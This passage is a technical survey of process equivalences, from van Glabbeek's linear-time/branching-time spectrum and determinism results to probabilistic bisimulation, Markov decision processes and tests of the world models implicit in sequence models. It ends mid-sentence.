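If only one of two processes is deterministic, they can have the same traces without being bisimilar. The cash machine ab is deterministic and has the same traces as ab+a, which sometimes keeps the card. But van Glabbeek proves that comparing refusals as well as traces is enough. If q is deterministic, every trace of p is a trace of q, and q can refuse an action after a trace whenever p can, then p and q are bisimilar. We don't have to assume that q's traces and refusals are also p's.

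The proof first shows that p and q have the same menu, I(p) = I(q). If p can do a, then a is a trace of p and so of q, which means q can do a. If p can't do a, then p can refuse a at the start, so q can too. The empty trace leads q to only one state, so q can't do a.

Let p –a→ p′, and let q′ be the only state q can reach by a. Putting a in front of any trace or refusal of p′ gives one of p. By assumption q has it too, and can have it only through q′, so the assumption also holds for p′ and q′. If we start instead from a step q –a→ q′, p also has an a-step because the menus are equal, and the same argument applies. The pairs that satisfy the assumption therefore form a bisimulation.

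This result limits what an implementer can do. Suppose we count p as a correct implementation of q when every failure pair of p is also a failure pair of q. Then every correct implementation of a deterministic specification is bisimilar to it. For example, if a designer specifies a(b+c), the machine that always offers both drinks, the builder has no choices left to make about the machine's behavior.

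### Comparisons in one direction

The one-sided comparisons don't all coincide on deterministic processes, because one process may have fewer options than another. Van Glabbeek shows that exactly three remain distinct, and uses the processes 0, a and a+b to tell them apart.

| Comparison of p with q | May p lack an option that q has? | Same as | 0 with a | a with a+b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace inclusion | yes | simulation | holds | holds |
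| Completed trace inclusion | yes, unless p then has no options left | completed simulation | fails | holds |
| Failure inclusion | no | bisimulation | fails | fails |

Failure inclusion allows no missing options because each one would be an extra refusal. All finer comparisons, such as ready simulation, therefore also reduce to bisimilarity.

When an agent removes a possibility from its model, trace inclusion is the useful way to compare the new model with the old one. If the old model is deterministic and has every trace of the new one, van Glabbeek's results imply that the old model can simulate the new one. Checking traces is then enough to establish a step-by-step correspondence between them.

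### Nondeterminism that no observer can detect

Suppose a turnstile has two internal latches, and each coin releases one of them at random. Two transitions labeled "coin" leave the closed state, so the process is nondeterministic. But each leads to a state that allows one push, and no observer can tell which latch opened.

In *Determinacy → (observation equivalence = trace equivalence)* (1985), Engelfriet calls a process determinate if any two states it can reach by the same trace are equivalent. He proves that the definition is the same whether "equivalent" means trace equivalent, failures equivalent or weakly bisimilar, and that these three equivalences coincide on determinate processes. The definition also covers processes with silent steps. For example, the kiosk a+τb is not determinate, because the empty trace leads both to a+τb, which can sell train tickets, and to b, which can't.

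For processes without silent steps, van Glabbeek derives the same results from a condition that looks weaker, namely that any two states reached by the same trace have the same menu. If p meets this condition, its menu after a trace σ consists of exactly the actions a for which σa is a trace, so the traces of p determine its refusals. The tree of p's trace set has the same traces and, by the same reasoning, the same refusals. Since the tree is deterministic, p is bisimilar to it.

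We can therefore tell whether a process's nondeterminism can ever show by looking for a trace that leads to two different menus. Both processes in pair B, a(bc+bd) and abc+abd, have such a trace, because after ab the menu may be {c} or {d}. Failures equivalence preserves determinacy, but trace equivalence doesn't, since a(b+c) and ab+ac have the same traces and only the first is determinate.

Van Glabbeek also finds a partial collapse for processes in which different states reached from the same state by arrows with the same label always have different menus. If two such processes have the same ready traces, their unfoldings are isomorphic, so ready trace equivalence is as fine as bisimulation on these processes. Trace equivalence is still coarser. For example, ab+a(b+c) and a(b+c) both meet the condition and have the same traces but aren't bisimilar.

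Vaandrager (1991), in *Determinism → (event structure isomorphism = step sequence equivalence)*, proves that most equivalences that take causal order into account coincide with one another on deterministic systems. But they still don't coincide with trace equivalence. For example, two processors that run jobs a and b independently have the same traces as one processor that runs them in either order. Both systems are deterministic, but only the one with two processors can run both jobs at once.

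### A process as a set of deterministic worlds

A model can be nondeterministic because the environment settles an outcome as it goes along, or because the outcome is already fixed but the modeler doesn't know it. *Possible worlds process algebras* (Veglioni and De Nicola, 1998) builds a semantics on the second reading. It treats a nondeterministic process as an incomplete specification, which stands for the set of deterministic processes that complete it, called its possible worlds. One specification refines another if every possible world of the first is also a possible world of the second.

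To construct a world, we follow the graph from the start and keep exactly one arrow for each available action at each point. Van Glabbeek defines a possible world of a process q as a deterministic process that q can ready-simulate, and calls two processes possible worlds equivalent if they have the same possible worlds.

| Process | Possible worlds |
|---|---|
| a(b+c) | a(b+c) |
| ab+ac | ab and ac |
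| a(bc+bd) | abc and abd |
| abc+abd | abc and abd |

Possible worlds therefore separate pair A and identify pair B. We choose between two interview arrows in a(bc+bd) and between two application arrows in abc+abd, but we get the same worlds. Van Glabbeek points out that this conflicts with the usual reading of the graph. After the application, a(bc+bd) is in a state where both answers are still possible, but neither abc nor abd contains such a state.

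Possible worlds equivalence, which lies between ready traces and ready simulation, is at least as fine as ready trace equivalence because every run of a process is a run of one of its worlds. To show that it is strictly finer, we can adapt an example from Veglioni and De Nicola. A game show begins (a), and a contestant opens the left door (b) or the right door (c) and finds a prize (d) or nothing (e). Two versions of the show are

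a(bd+ce) + a(be+cd) and a(bd+be+cd+ce).

In the one-prize game, on the left, the host hides one prize behind one of two doors. In the independent game, on the right, each door may or may not have a prize behind it, regardless of what is behind the other. The games have the same ready traces because a contestant opens only one door, and in both games that door may or may not have a prize behind it. But the one-prize game has two worlds and the independent game has four, including one with two prizes and one with none.

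Van Glabbeek describes an observer who tests for possible worlds by making copies but may not press the same button on two copies of the same state. This observer can open both doors, one on each copy, but can't attend the same interview twice, which is necessary to tell pair B apart.

If a process can return to a state, we also have to decide whether a world makes one permanent choice there or chooses again on each visit. Suppose we plug in a lamp (a) and then flick its switch (b) repeatedly. Each flick may break the lamp, after which the switch no longer moves. If the choice is permanent, the lamp breaks at the first flick or never. Otherwise, it may break at any flick. Veglioni and De Nicola gave one definition of each kind and claimed that the two agree, but van Glabbeek shows that they differ even on finite processes. He adopts the version with new choices. With permanent choices, two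 graphs with the same unfolding can have different worlds.

### Moving all the uncertainty to the start

Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, gives a similar construction for models with probabilities. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) has hidden states, actions and observations, like de Blanc's models. It specifies the probability of each starting state, transition and observation. Armstrong leaves out the rewards that POMDPs usually include.

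He calls two environments equivalent if every history has the same probability in both, whatever policy the agent follows. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the history so far. His finer notion, counterfactual equivalence, is defined for several agents sharing an environment. If two of them are in the same state on the same turn and choose the same action, they move to the same next state and see the same observation. Two environments are counterfactually equivalent if, for any policies the agents follow, every combination of their histories has the same joint probability in both. A single agent is a special case, so counterfactually equivalent environments are always equivalent.

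In both door games, each door has an even chance of hiding a prize, so a single contestant wins half the time. If two contestants share a game and open different doors, the chance that both win is one quarter in the independent game and zero in the one-prize game. Armstrong's example has the same structure, with two actions that each have two possible outcomes.

His main theorem is that for any environment and any number of turns m, some environment with deterministic transitions and observations is counterfactually equivalent to it for m turns. The only uncertainty left is about the initial state. The construction has three steps:

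1. Draw up every complete table that fixes the starting state, the next state for each combination of state, action and turn, and the observation for each state and turn.
2. Give each table the probability that the original environment would settle all its chances in that way.
3. Let each state of the new environment consist of an original state, a table and the number of turns so far. Each step looks up its result in the table, which never changes.

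Agents who share a table see what they would see in the original environment if its random outcomes had been the ones in the table, so all the joint probabilities match. The construction uses many more states than necessary. Armstrong calculates that it uses 488,281,250 states for a single turn of a five-state example, although eight would be enough. The number of states grows with m, so the construction needs infinitely many states for an unlimited number of turns.

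Therefore, no finite series of observations can show that the world itself is random. An agent can always attribute its surprises to ignorance of the initial state. The choice of deterministic model also doesn't matter, provided it is counterfactually equivalent to the original. Armstrong proves that if one of these models can express a quantity that an agent can learn about the initial state, such as the probability that the right door hides a prize, then all the others can too.

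Equivalence alone doesn't preserve these quantities. If a contestant opens the left door and finds nothing, the right door certainly hides a prize in the one-prize game, but in the independent game the probability is still one half. A contestant may also want to avoid opening an empty door when the other hides a prize. That outcome occurs half the time in the one-prize game and a quarter of the time in the independent game. Counterfactual equivalence distinguishes the two games.

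However, counterfactual equivalence also depends on how a model divides the world into states. Suppose two corridors lead to one room, where an agent can toss a coin. By Armstrong's definition, two agents who arrive by different corridors and toss on the same turn get the same result. In a model with two identical rooms, one for each corridor, the results are independent. The two rooms are bisimilar, even if we compare probabilities, but the models aren't counterfactually equivalent. Conversely, the two employers in pair B aren't bisimilar, but they are counterfactually equivalent if they make offers equally often, so neither notion is finer than the other.

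### Testing sequence models for states

In a deterministic world, each history leads to one state. We can therefore test a system that predicts sequences by checking whether it treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, makes this precise by counting two histories as equivalent if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual statement that a finite automaton can recognize a language exactly when the histories fall into finitely many classes. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class.

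*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that, in a deterministic system, two valid histories belong to the same class exactly when, after any continuation, the same actions are valid for both. By Park's theorem, such histories lead to bisimilar states.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) based a test on this theorem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They first show why checking single predictions isn't enough. In a simplified version of Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always picks a column at random has no information about the board, but if each column can hold 1,000 disks, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

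Their test therefore compares continuations of any length. Compression requires the model to allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Distinction requires it to find the shortest continuations that only one of the states allows when two histories lead to different states. Precision is the share of the model's differences that exist in the world, and recall is the share of the world's differences that the model finds.

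They wrote taxi routes in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections, as lists of turns and trained transformers to predict the next turn. They generated the routes as shortest paths, as shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and as random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
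| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models almost always predicted a legal turn, but even the best one treated histories that lead to the same state differently half the time. This inconsistency mattered when the researchers forced detours. The shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds with detours at 1% of turns, and to below a tenth at 10%. The random-walk model still completed at least half its routes with detours at 75% of turns.

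Similarly, an Othello model trained on championship games failed to group most openings that lead to the same board, while one trained on synthetic games did well, although earlier tests had scored the two about equally. Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. These scores are for systems from 2024 and earlier.

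Later work examined what such models use in place of the state. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on a few labelled histories. They then checked whether the model gave the same label to histories that lead to the same state. In Othello and in simple grid-like worlds, the models tended to group histories by their legal next moves. This matches the grouping after round 1 of partition refinement, which compares only menus.

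Other researchers changed what the test compares. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) measures compression inside the network by the share of active neurons that two histories with the same state have in common. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) groups together histories that an agent with limited memory and time can't tell apart, so a weaker agent gets a smaller model.

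Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, criticize the 2024 test for requiring the world to be a finite automaton and for counting a continuation as possible only if the model gives each step a probability above a cutoff, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1%. Balogh and Jelasity consider any such cutoff arbitrary. They ask only for soundness, meaning that after every legal history the model's chosen next move is legal. They prefer this one-sided requirement because no learner can be sure of recovering a language exactly from samples, while soundness is possible at least in theory.

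In their chess experiments, an adversary plays white and always chooses the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. None of their 24 models was sound. One model, trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token, made an illegal move in 97% of games against this adversary. It did so in 17% of games when white instead played the legal moves to which the model gave the highest probability.

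## Probabilities in place of bare possibilities

Van Glabbeek's spectrum leaves out how likely events are, so it can't distinguish a fair coin from a biased one. To do that, we have to put probabilities on the transitions.

In the simplest probabilistic model, each state has at most one response to each action. If a state s can do an action a, the response is a probability distribution Δ over next states, and s moves to s′ with probability Δ(s′). The environment picks the action, and the next state is drawn from Δ. Process theorists call such systems reactive, and Larsen and Skou worked with a version of them in 1991.

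Two states of a reactive system are trace equivalent if every sequence of actions has the same probability of succeeding from both. An equivalence relation R on the states is a probabilistic bisimulation if, whenever s R t, the states s and t have the same probability of moving by a into C, for every action a and every class C of R. Only the total probability of moving into each class matters, so the turnstile with two interchangeable latches is bisimilar to one with a single latch, even if a coin toss determines which latch releases, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7.

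### Pair B with even odds

Suppose both employers in pair B make an offer half the time. The early employer decides when it receives the application, so a leads to bc or to bd with probability 1/2 each. The late employer decides at the interview, so a leads to a single state, from which b leads to c or to d with probability 1/2 each. For both employers, a and ab each have probability 1, and abc and abd each have probability 1/2, so the two are trace equivalent.

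The two employers aren't bisimilar. An interview leads to an offer with probability 1 from bc, 0 from bd and 1/2 from the late employer's state, so these three states belong to three different classes. An application therefore leads into different classes for each of them.

We can detect the difference by copying the state after a, which we did before without probabilities. Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence*, give three rules for the probability Pr(s, t) that a state s passes a test t:

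- Pr(s, ω) = 1, where ω is the test that always succeeds;
- Pr(s, a·t) is the sum of Δ(s′) · Pr(s′, t) over all next states s′, or 0 if s can't do a;
- Pr(s, ⟨t₁, t₂⟩) = Pr(s, t₁) · Pr(s, t₂), where t₁ and t₂ run on separate copies of s.

The last rule multiplies because each copy draws its outcomes independently.

Let t be "b, then c". We do a, copy the state and run t on both copies:

- early employer: 1/2 · (1 · 1) + 1/2 · (0 · 0) = 1/2
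- late employer: 1 · (1/2 · 1/2) = 1/4

Before the copying, the probability of passing t is either 1 or 0 for the early employer and always 1/2 for the late one. The average is 1/2 for both, and traces depend only on this average. The probability that two copies both pass is the average of the squares, which is 1/2 for the early employer and 1/4 for the late one.

An agent that can run one of these models but not inspect it can use copies to gather evidence about which one it has. If the employer decides late, the two copies end the same way only half the time, so the chance that ten separate applications, each copied once, all give matching pairs is 1/1024.

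### Why copying is enough

Larsen and Skou proved in 1991 that tests of this kind characterize probabilistic bisimulation. Their observer also records which parts of a test failed, and two states are bisimilar exactly when every set of such records is equally likely from both. The theorem assumes that all transition probabilities are multiples of some fixed number ε, which rules out a system whose nth state succeeds with probability 1/n.

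Van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues (2005), in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, removed this assumption and extended the result to systems with a continuum of states. They also showed that the observer doesn't need to record failures. Two states are bisimilar exactly when they pass every test built from the three rules above with the same probability.

Their proof uses advanced topology, but Deng and Feng found an elementary one for finite systems. Suppose s₁ and s₂ pass every test with the same probability and both can do a. We sort all states into classes C₁, …, Cₙ, putting two states together if they pass every test with the same probability. We must show that a leads into each class with the same probability from s₁ as from s₂. Let xᵢ be the difference between these two probabilities for Cᵢ.

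Suppose first that a single test t has a different positive pass probability pᵢ for each class. We do a, make m copies and run t on all of them. Since s₁ and s₂ pass this test equally often,

p₁ᵐx₁ + p₂ᵐx₂ + … + pₙᵐxₙ = 0

for every m. Taking m from 1 to n gives n equations, and because the pᵢ are distinct and positive, their only solution is x₁ = … = xₙ = 0. In general no single test may separate all the classes. But Deng and Feng show how to combine tests, with enough copies of each, into one that has distinct positive pass probabilities for some classes and 0 for the rest. The equations settle the classes with positive probabilities, and we repeat the argument for the others.

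The logic can be simplified in a similar way. Larsen and Skou's version of Hennessy-Milner logic contains "and", "or", formulas that hold when a leads to a state satisfying φ with probability above q, and formulas that hold when a is impossible. Desharnais, Edalat and Panangaden showed in 2002 that ⊤, "and" and the probability formulas are enough, so the logic needs no negation.

Without probabilities, we needed two negations to separate abc+a(bc+b) from a(bc+b). If every choice in both is a fair coin flip, a formula without negation separates them: "with probability above 0.4, a leads to a state from which b leads, with probability above 0.6, to a state where c is possible." The first employer satisfies it because it reaches bc with probability 1/2, and from there an offer is always possible after the interview. The second does not, because it always reaches bc+b, where the chance is only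 1/2.

Negation is unnecessary because we can subtract probabilities. If we know for every threshold q whether a leads to a state where φ holds with probability above q, we know the exact probability. Subtracting it from the total probability of a gives the probability of reaching a state where φ fails. With bare possibilities, we can know that some a-step leads to a state where φ holds without knowing whether another leads to a state where it fails.

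One-sided comparisons do need "or" as well. Suppose one shop sells torches that each light half the time, while in another shop half the torches always light and half never do, and a buyer can't tell which kind they have. If we copy a purchased torch, both copies light with probability 1/4 for the first shop and 1/2 for the second. The second shop never does worse on tests that combine parts only with "and". But at least one of the two copies lights with probability 3/4 for the first shop and 1/2 for the second. Van Breugel and colleagues prove that one state can simulate another exactly when it does at least as well on every test that may use both "and" and "or".

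These theorems require exact equality, so a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 isn't bisimilar to one with probability 0.5001. An agent that estimates probabilities from data will almost never find two models exactly equivalent. Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues therefore defined a distance that measures how far two states are from being bisimilar.

### Choices without odds

Some choices have no known probability. Suppose a fairground machine releases a red, green or blue box when someone presses "play". A red box always contains a prize, a green box does half the time, and a blue box never does. The machine has three settings, and we don't know how the operator chooses among them. The table gives the chances of red, green and blue for each setting of two such machines.

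| Setting | Machine 1 | Chance of a prize | Machine 2 | Chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 75% | 60%, 10%, 30% | 65% |
| 2 | 30%, 10%, 60% | 35% | 10%, 30%, 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 10%, 60%, 30% | 40% | 30%, 60%, 10% | 60% |

To model this, we let a state have several arrows with the same label, each leading to its own probability distribution. A scheduler is a rule that picks one of the available arrows at each point, and the next state is then drawn at random from that arrow's distribution. In this example, the operator acts as the scheduler.

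Without a scheduler, "play, then red" has no single probability, so we have to decide how to compare two sets of probabilities. Bernardo, De Nicola and Loreti (2013), in *The Spectrum of Strong Behavioral Equivalences for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes*, study three ways of doing this:

- all at once: for every scheduler of one process, some scheduler of the other gives every event the same probability;
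- one at a time: for every event and every scheduler of one process, some scheduler of the other gives that event the same probability, and different events may need different schedulers;
- extremes: for every event, the highest and lowest probabilities are the same.

Suppose the player can see the colours. On both machines, each colour has a chance of 10%, 30% or 60%, depending on the setting. The machines are therefore trace equivalent if we compare one event at a time, but not if we compare all events at once, because no setting of machine 2 gives the colours chances of 60%, 30% and 10% in that order. If we add a fourth setting to machine 1, with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, we can detect it by comparing one event at a time, since no other setting gives red a 40% chance. We can't detect it by comparing only the highest and lowest chance of each event.

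### How the spectrum multiplies

Applying the three comparisons to traces, completed traces, failures, readiness, failure traces and ready traces gives 18 equivalences. Bernardo and colleagues classify these along with five versions of testing and three of bisimulation, for a total of 26. The three comparisons give the same trace equivalence and the same bisimulation on processes without probabilities and on processes without nondeterminism, and differ only on processes that have both.

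| Comparison | Machines 1 and 2, colours visible | Machine 1 with and without the fourth setting | Failures and readiness | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | differ | differ | coincide | finer than every other equivalence |
| One at a time | same | differ | incomparable | incomparable with every trace-based or testing equivalence |
| Extremes | same | same | incomparable | incomparable with every trace-based or testing equivalence |

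Failures and readiness coincide in the top row for finitely branching processes because we can subtract again. Under a fixed scheduler, the probabilities of refusing each set of actions determine the probability of each exact menu of available actions. If b and c are the only actions, the chance that both are possible is 1 minus the chance of refusing b, minus the chance of refusing c, plus the chance of refusing both.

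This merger conflicts with another claim in the same paper, that all 18 trace-based equivalences reduce to the classical ones on processes without probabilities. The drinks machines ab+ac and ab+ac+a(b+c) have the same failure pairs but different ready pairs. Suppose we compare all failures at once. A scheduler that leads the second machine to b+c makes the probabilities of refusing b and of refusing c after the coin both 0, and no scheduler of the first machine does that. So the new equivalence distinguishes these two machines, which classical failures equivalence does not.

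In the other rows, the subtraction fails because each refusal may need a different scheduler. Readiness no longer implies failures, because the probability of refusing b is a sum over several menus, and matching each menu's probability separately doesn't guarantee that the sums match.

For the same reason, bisimulation is no longer the finest equivalence. Suppose the boxes are wrapped so that the player can't see their colours. The red, green and blue states still belong to different classes because they have different chances of a prize. If we match one group of classes at a time, the two machines are bisimilar, because each colour has the same three chances on both, and so does each pair of colours. For example, the chance of red or green is 90%, 40% or 70% on machine 1 and 70%, 40% or 90% on machine 2. But the highest probability of playing, opening the box and finding a prize is 75% on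 machine 1 and 65% on machine 2, so even the coarsest trace equivalence in the classification distinguishes them. The weaker ways of matching thus preserve the probability of the next step but not of a sequence of steps.

Bernardo and colleagues consider only schedulers that pick a single arrow. If a scheduler may also choose at random, the fourth setting adds nothing to machine 1, because an operator who uses settings 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 9/19, 6/19 and 4/19 produces exactly 40%, 30% and 30%.

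### Tests that pay out

Wang and Larsen extended De Nicola and Hennessy's tests to these processes in 1992, as Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues recall in *Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes*. We compare processes by their highest and lowest probabilities of success over all schedulers, which replace "may pass" and "must pass".

A test may now flip coins itself, which gives it some of the power of copying. Suppose pair B has no probabilities, so a scheduler makes the employer's decision. As the test does a, it flips a fair coin to decide whether to continue with b, c or with b, d. With abc+abd, the scheduler picks a branch before the coin's result can influence it, so the test succeeds with probability at most 1/2. With a(bc+bd), the scheduler picks at the interview, after the coin has landed, so it can always match the result and the highest success probability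 is 1. The test therefore distinguishes two processes that testing equivalence without probabilities treats as equivalent.

We should accept this result only if the employer could know how the tester's coin landed. Otherwise, the probability of 1 is an overestimate. Bernardo and colleagues avoid the overestimate by comparing successes separately for each trace. With either employer, the highest probability of success is 1/2 along abc and 1/2 along abd.

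In reward testing, a test ends in a payoff instead of success, and we compare the expected payoffs that two processes allow. Suppose a player gets €10 for a red box, €5 for a green one and nothing for a blue one. The best expected payoff is €7.50 on machine 1 and €6.50 on machine 2. Adding the fourth setting to machine 1 changes neither its best nor its worst expected payoff, whatever amounts we assign to the colors, because the expected payoff of a mixture of settings can't be higher than that of the best setting or lower than that of the worst.

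If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, reward testing is no stronger than testing with coin flips. We can replace a payoff of 0.5 with a coin flip that leads to success half the time, so the expected payoff becomes the probability of success. We can rescale larger payoffs to fit this range.

In *Real-Reward Testing for Probabilistic Processes* (2011), Deng, van Glabbeek, Hennessy and Morgan also consider payoffs that can be any real number, including negative ones. If we reverse the sign of every payoff in a test, the new best expected payoff is the old worst one with its sign reversed. So q's best payoff is at least as high as p's on every test if and only if q's worst payoff is no higher than p's on every test. Two processes that agree on all best payoffs therefore agree on all worst ones.

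Negative payoffs can also reveal differences that endless internal running would otherwise hide. Compare a process that only takes silent steps with one that takes silent steps but may do the action a at any point. Suppose an endless silent run pays 0. If payoffs can't be negative, both processes have a worst payoff of 0 on every test that doesn't pay out at the start, since each can run forever without doing anything visible. A test that charges €1 for a gives them worst payoffs of 0 and −€1, respectively.

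### Trajectories in Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process specifies, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state and of a numerical reward. Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning use these processes to model an agent's environment. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) compares trace equivalence with bisimulation for these processes.

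Bisimilar states of a Markov decision process must have the same rewards and the same probabilities of reaching each class. The condition on rewards is essential if every action is always available. Without it, as van Breugel and colleagues note, all states would be bisimilar, since we could put them in a single class that every action reaches with probability 1.

Castro and colleagues first define a trajectory as a sequence of rewards and states. Two states are trajectory equivalent if, for every fixed sequence of actions, every trajectory has the same probability from both. This relation is finer than bisimulation. Suppose two rooms are identical except for their numbers. An agent that starts in s enters either room with equal probability, while one that starts in s′ always enters room 2. The two starting states are bisimilar, but their trajectories differ because they contain the room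 numbers. By this standard, two copies of a model count as disagreeing even if they differ only in how their states are numbered.

They then replace each state in the trajectory by the group of states with the same immediate rewards. The resulting equivalence is coarser than bisimulation, and their counterexample has the same structure as pair B. Suppose a job pays nothing in the first month, 1 in the second, and then the same salary, either 1 or 2, every month after that. One firm settles the later salary during the first month and another during the second. At both firms, each of the two possible salary records has probability 1/2, but the firms' starting states aren't bisimilar.

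Repeating this construction gives bisimulation. After the first round, we group states by their trajectories instead of their immediate rewards, record the new groups in the trajectories, and compare again. In the example, the first regrouping separates second-month employees into those whose salary will rise, those whose salary won't, and those for whom it is still open. The next comparison separates the firms, because only one leads to the open state. Bisimilarity is the grouping that further rounds leave unchanged, and no fixed number of rounds is enough to reach it for all processes. Castro and colleagues suggest that an agent could approximate the rounds from sampled trajectories, without knowing the transition probabilities.

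An agent that can't see the state has a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, which it updates after every action and observation. Castro and colleagues consider two definitions of bisimulation for beliefs. In the stronger one, the two updated beliefs must again be bisimilar after each action and observation. This is the same as trajectory equivalence over observations and rewards, because a belief, an action and an observation determine the next belief, making the process deterministic, as in Park's theorem.

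The weaker definition compares the probabilities of observations and the probabilities of reaching each class of beliefs, but not which observation leads to which class. Suppose a lamp shows red or green with equal probability, and a machine then works or jams. In one model the machine works after green and jams after red, and in the other the reverse happens. The weaker definition treats the two models as equivalent, although an agent that relies on the lamp would make opposite predictions under them.

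An agent that applies for a job and can't look inside the firm therefore can't tell the two employers in pair B apart when the odds are even. Its belief about the early employer is divided between two hidden states, and its belief about the late employer assigns all the probability to one. Both beliefs predict the same letters with the same probabilities, so they are bisimilar under the stronger definition.

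Comparing beliefs is also easier than comparing sets of possible states. To find the probability of an observation sequence under a belief, we multiply the belief in each hidden state by the probability of the sequence from that state, then add the results. With n hidden states, each sequence corresponds to a list of n numbers, and at most n such lists can be linearly independent. Littman, Sutton and Singh showed in 2002 that the probabilities of at most n sequences, called "core tests", are enough to compute the probability of every other sequence. We can find core tests by extending sequences one step at a time and stopping when no extension gives a list independent of those already found. If two beliefs give every core test the same probability, they do so for all sequences. This comparison takes polynomial time, unlike any known method for trace equivalence without probabilities.

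## Arguments over the right equivalence

An agent's old and new models agree under every equivalence from traces to bisimulation if they are bisimilar, and under none of them if their traces differ. The choice of equivalence therefore matters only for models that have the same traces but aren't bisimilar, like the processes in pairs A and B. Bloom and colleagues start from the problem of making this choice. They think a programming language should come with a definition of when two programs do the same thing, but there are often many candidates and no clear way to choose among them.

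### An equivalence for each application

Van Glabbeek doesn't look for a single true equivalence and would choose one to suit each application. According to TU Delft's course slides *System Validation*, it follows that the chosen equivalence should ignore immaterial differences between systems, distinguish systems that differ in important ways, and be compositional.

An engineer can choose an equivalence by listing what the application needs and ruling out the equivalences that don't meet those needs. The table does this with van Glabbeek's results for the eleven equivalences of the spectrum and possible worlds.

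| The application needs | Equivalences that fail |
|---|---|
| to detect deadlock | traces, simulation |
| to run systems in step with partners | completed traces |
| the operators of languages such as CCS and CSP | completed traces, possible worlds |
| to give some actions priority over others | all except ready traces, ready simulation, bisimulation and perhaps possible worlds |

Van Glabbeek expects possible worlds to pass the test for priorities but gives no proof. An engineer who needs only the upper two rows can use failures equivalence, which is fully abstract for them. If the application also uses priorities, failures equivalence is not enough.

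The procedure works only if somebody knows what the surroundings can do. In security, the surroundings include an attacker whose abilities we may not know. Minami (2019), in *Trace Equivalence and Epistemic Logic to Express Security Properties*, observes that process theorists express security properties as equivalences, but that it isn't clear which equivalence is suitable. Suppose a voting system should hide how each person voted. We can require that an election in which Ann votes yes and Bob votes no is equivalent to one in which they swap votes. An equivalence that is too coarse can pass an insecure system because it leaves out something the attacker can do, and one that is too fine can reject a secure system over a difference that no attacker can detect. Minami uses trace equivalence, proves that it is compositional in the process language under study, and adds a logic of knowledge for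 that language.

### The coarsest adequate equivalence

Several equivalences may meet all the requirements. Van Glabbeek calls the coarsest of them a natural choice, because more pairs of systems are equivalent under it than under any of the others. Two systems may be provably equivalent under it but not equivalent under a finer one. Hoare took a similar approach when he designed his language CSP. In a passage that de Frutos Escrig and colleagues quote, he says he made as many identifications as possible and kept only the most essential distinctions.

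The usual objection to coarse equivalences is that they take too long to check, since checking trace equivalence can take exponential time and checking bisimilarity can't. Van Glabbeek answers with an argument he credits to Valmari. Bisimilar systems are trace equivalent, so a proof of bisimilarity is also a proof of trace equivalence. Proving trace equivalence is therefore never harder than proving bisimilarity. The hard cases must be systems that are trace equivalent but not bisimilar, and their trace equivalence can't be proved by showing bisimilarity.

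Pair B is a small example of this. Partition refinement separates a(bc+bd) from abc+abd after three rounds, so they are not bisimilar. The subset construction then shows that they have the same traces and refusals. An engineer who stopped after the first check would have rejected a replacement that no partner running in step can distinguish from the original.

Valmari's argument applies only to proofs that two systems agree. An algorithm that must also answer "no" correctly can't stop when the bisimilarity check fails, and in the worst case it still takes exponential time. How much this matters depends on how often the bisimilarity check settles the question. Bisping found that trace equivalence and bisimilarity mostly coincide in a standard collection of larger systems, which suggests that the check often does.

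### The finest convenient equivalence

The case for the coarsest adequate equivalence holds only if we know the requirements and they won't change. Van Glabbeek points out that we may not be certain how the environment can interact with a system, and that someone may later move the system to a more powerful environment. We then have to redo any verification based on the old requirements from the beginning. He therefore recommends using the finest convenient equivalence when the requirements are unstable.

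An engineer who compares the two login systems by their ready pairs will find them equivalent and replace one with the other, and the replacement will fail if somebody later gives printing priority over searching. Comparing their ready traces would have revealed the difference beforehand.

Hoare explains Milner's choice for CCS in a similar way. CCS is meant as a framework for a family of models, each of which may equate more processes than CCS does but not fewer. It should therefore equate two processes only if every model in the family does.

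A finer equivalence is not always more robust, however. The employers a(bc+b) and abc+a(bc+b) are 2-nested simulation equivalent. Suppose each employer archives the file (d) as soon as it can do nothing else. They become a(bcd+bd) and abcd+a(bcd+bd), which are no longer 2-nested simulation equivalent. The state bcd can't simulate bcd+bd, because bcd+bd can archive the file directly after the interview and bcd has to make an offer first. The new employers are still ready simulation equivalent, even though ready simulation equivalence is coarser. So an engineer who expects new operators has to check that the chosen equivalence is compositional for them, and can't rely on its position in the spectrum.

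Van Glabbeek considers bisimulation a safe choice because he finds it hard to imagine an environment that distinguishes bisimilar processes. This holds only for environments that deal with the same actions in new ways. An environment that splits one action into two steps, measures how long an action takes or counts how often each outcome occurs can distinguish bisimilar processes. Bisimulation also rejects more replacements that would have worked than coarser equivalences do.

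### The limit of observation

Bloom and colleagues reject bisimulation as a definition of correctness. Their argument rests on two premises:

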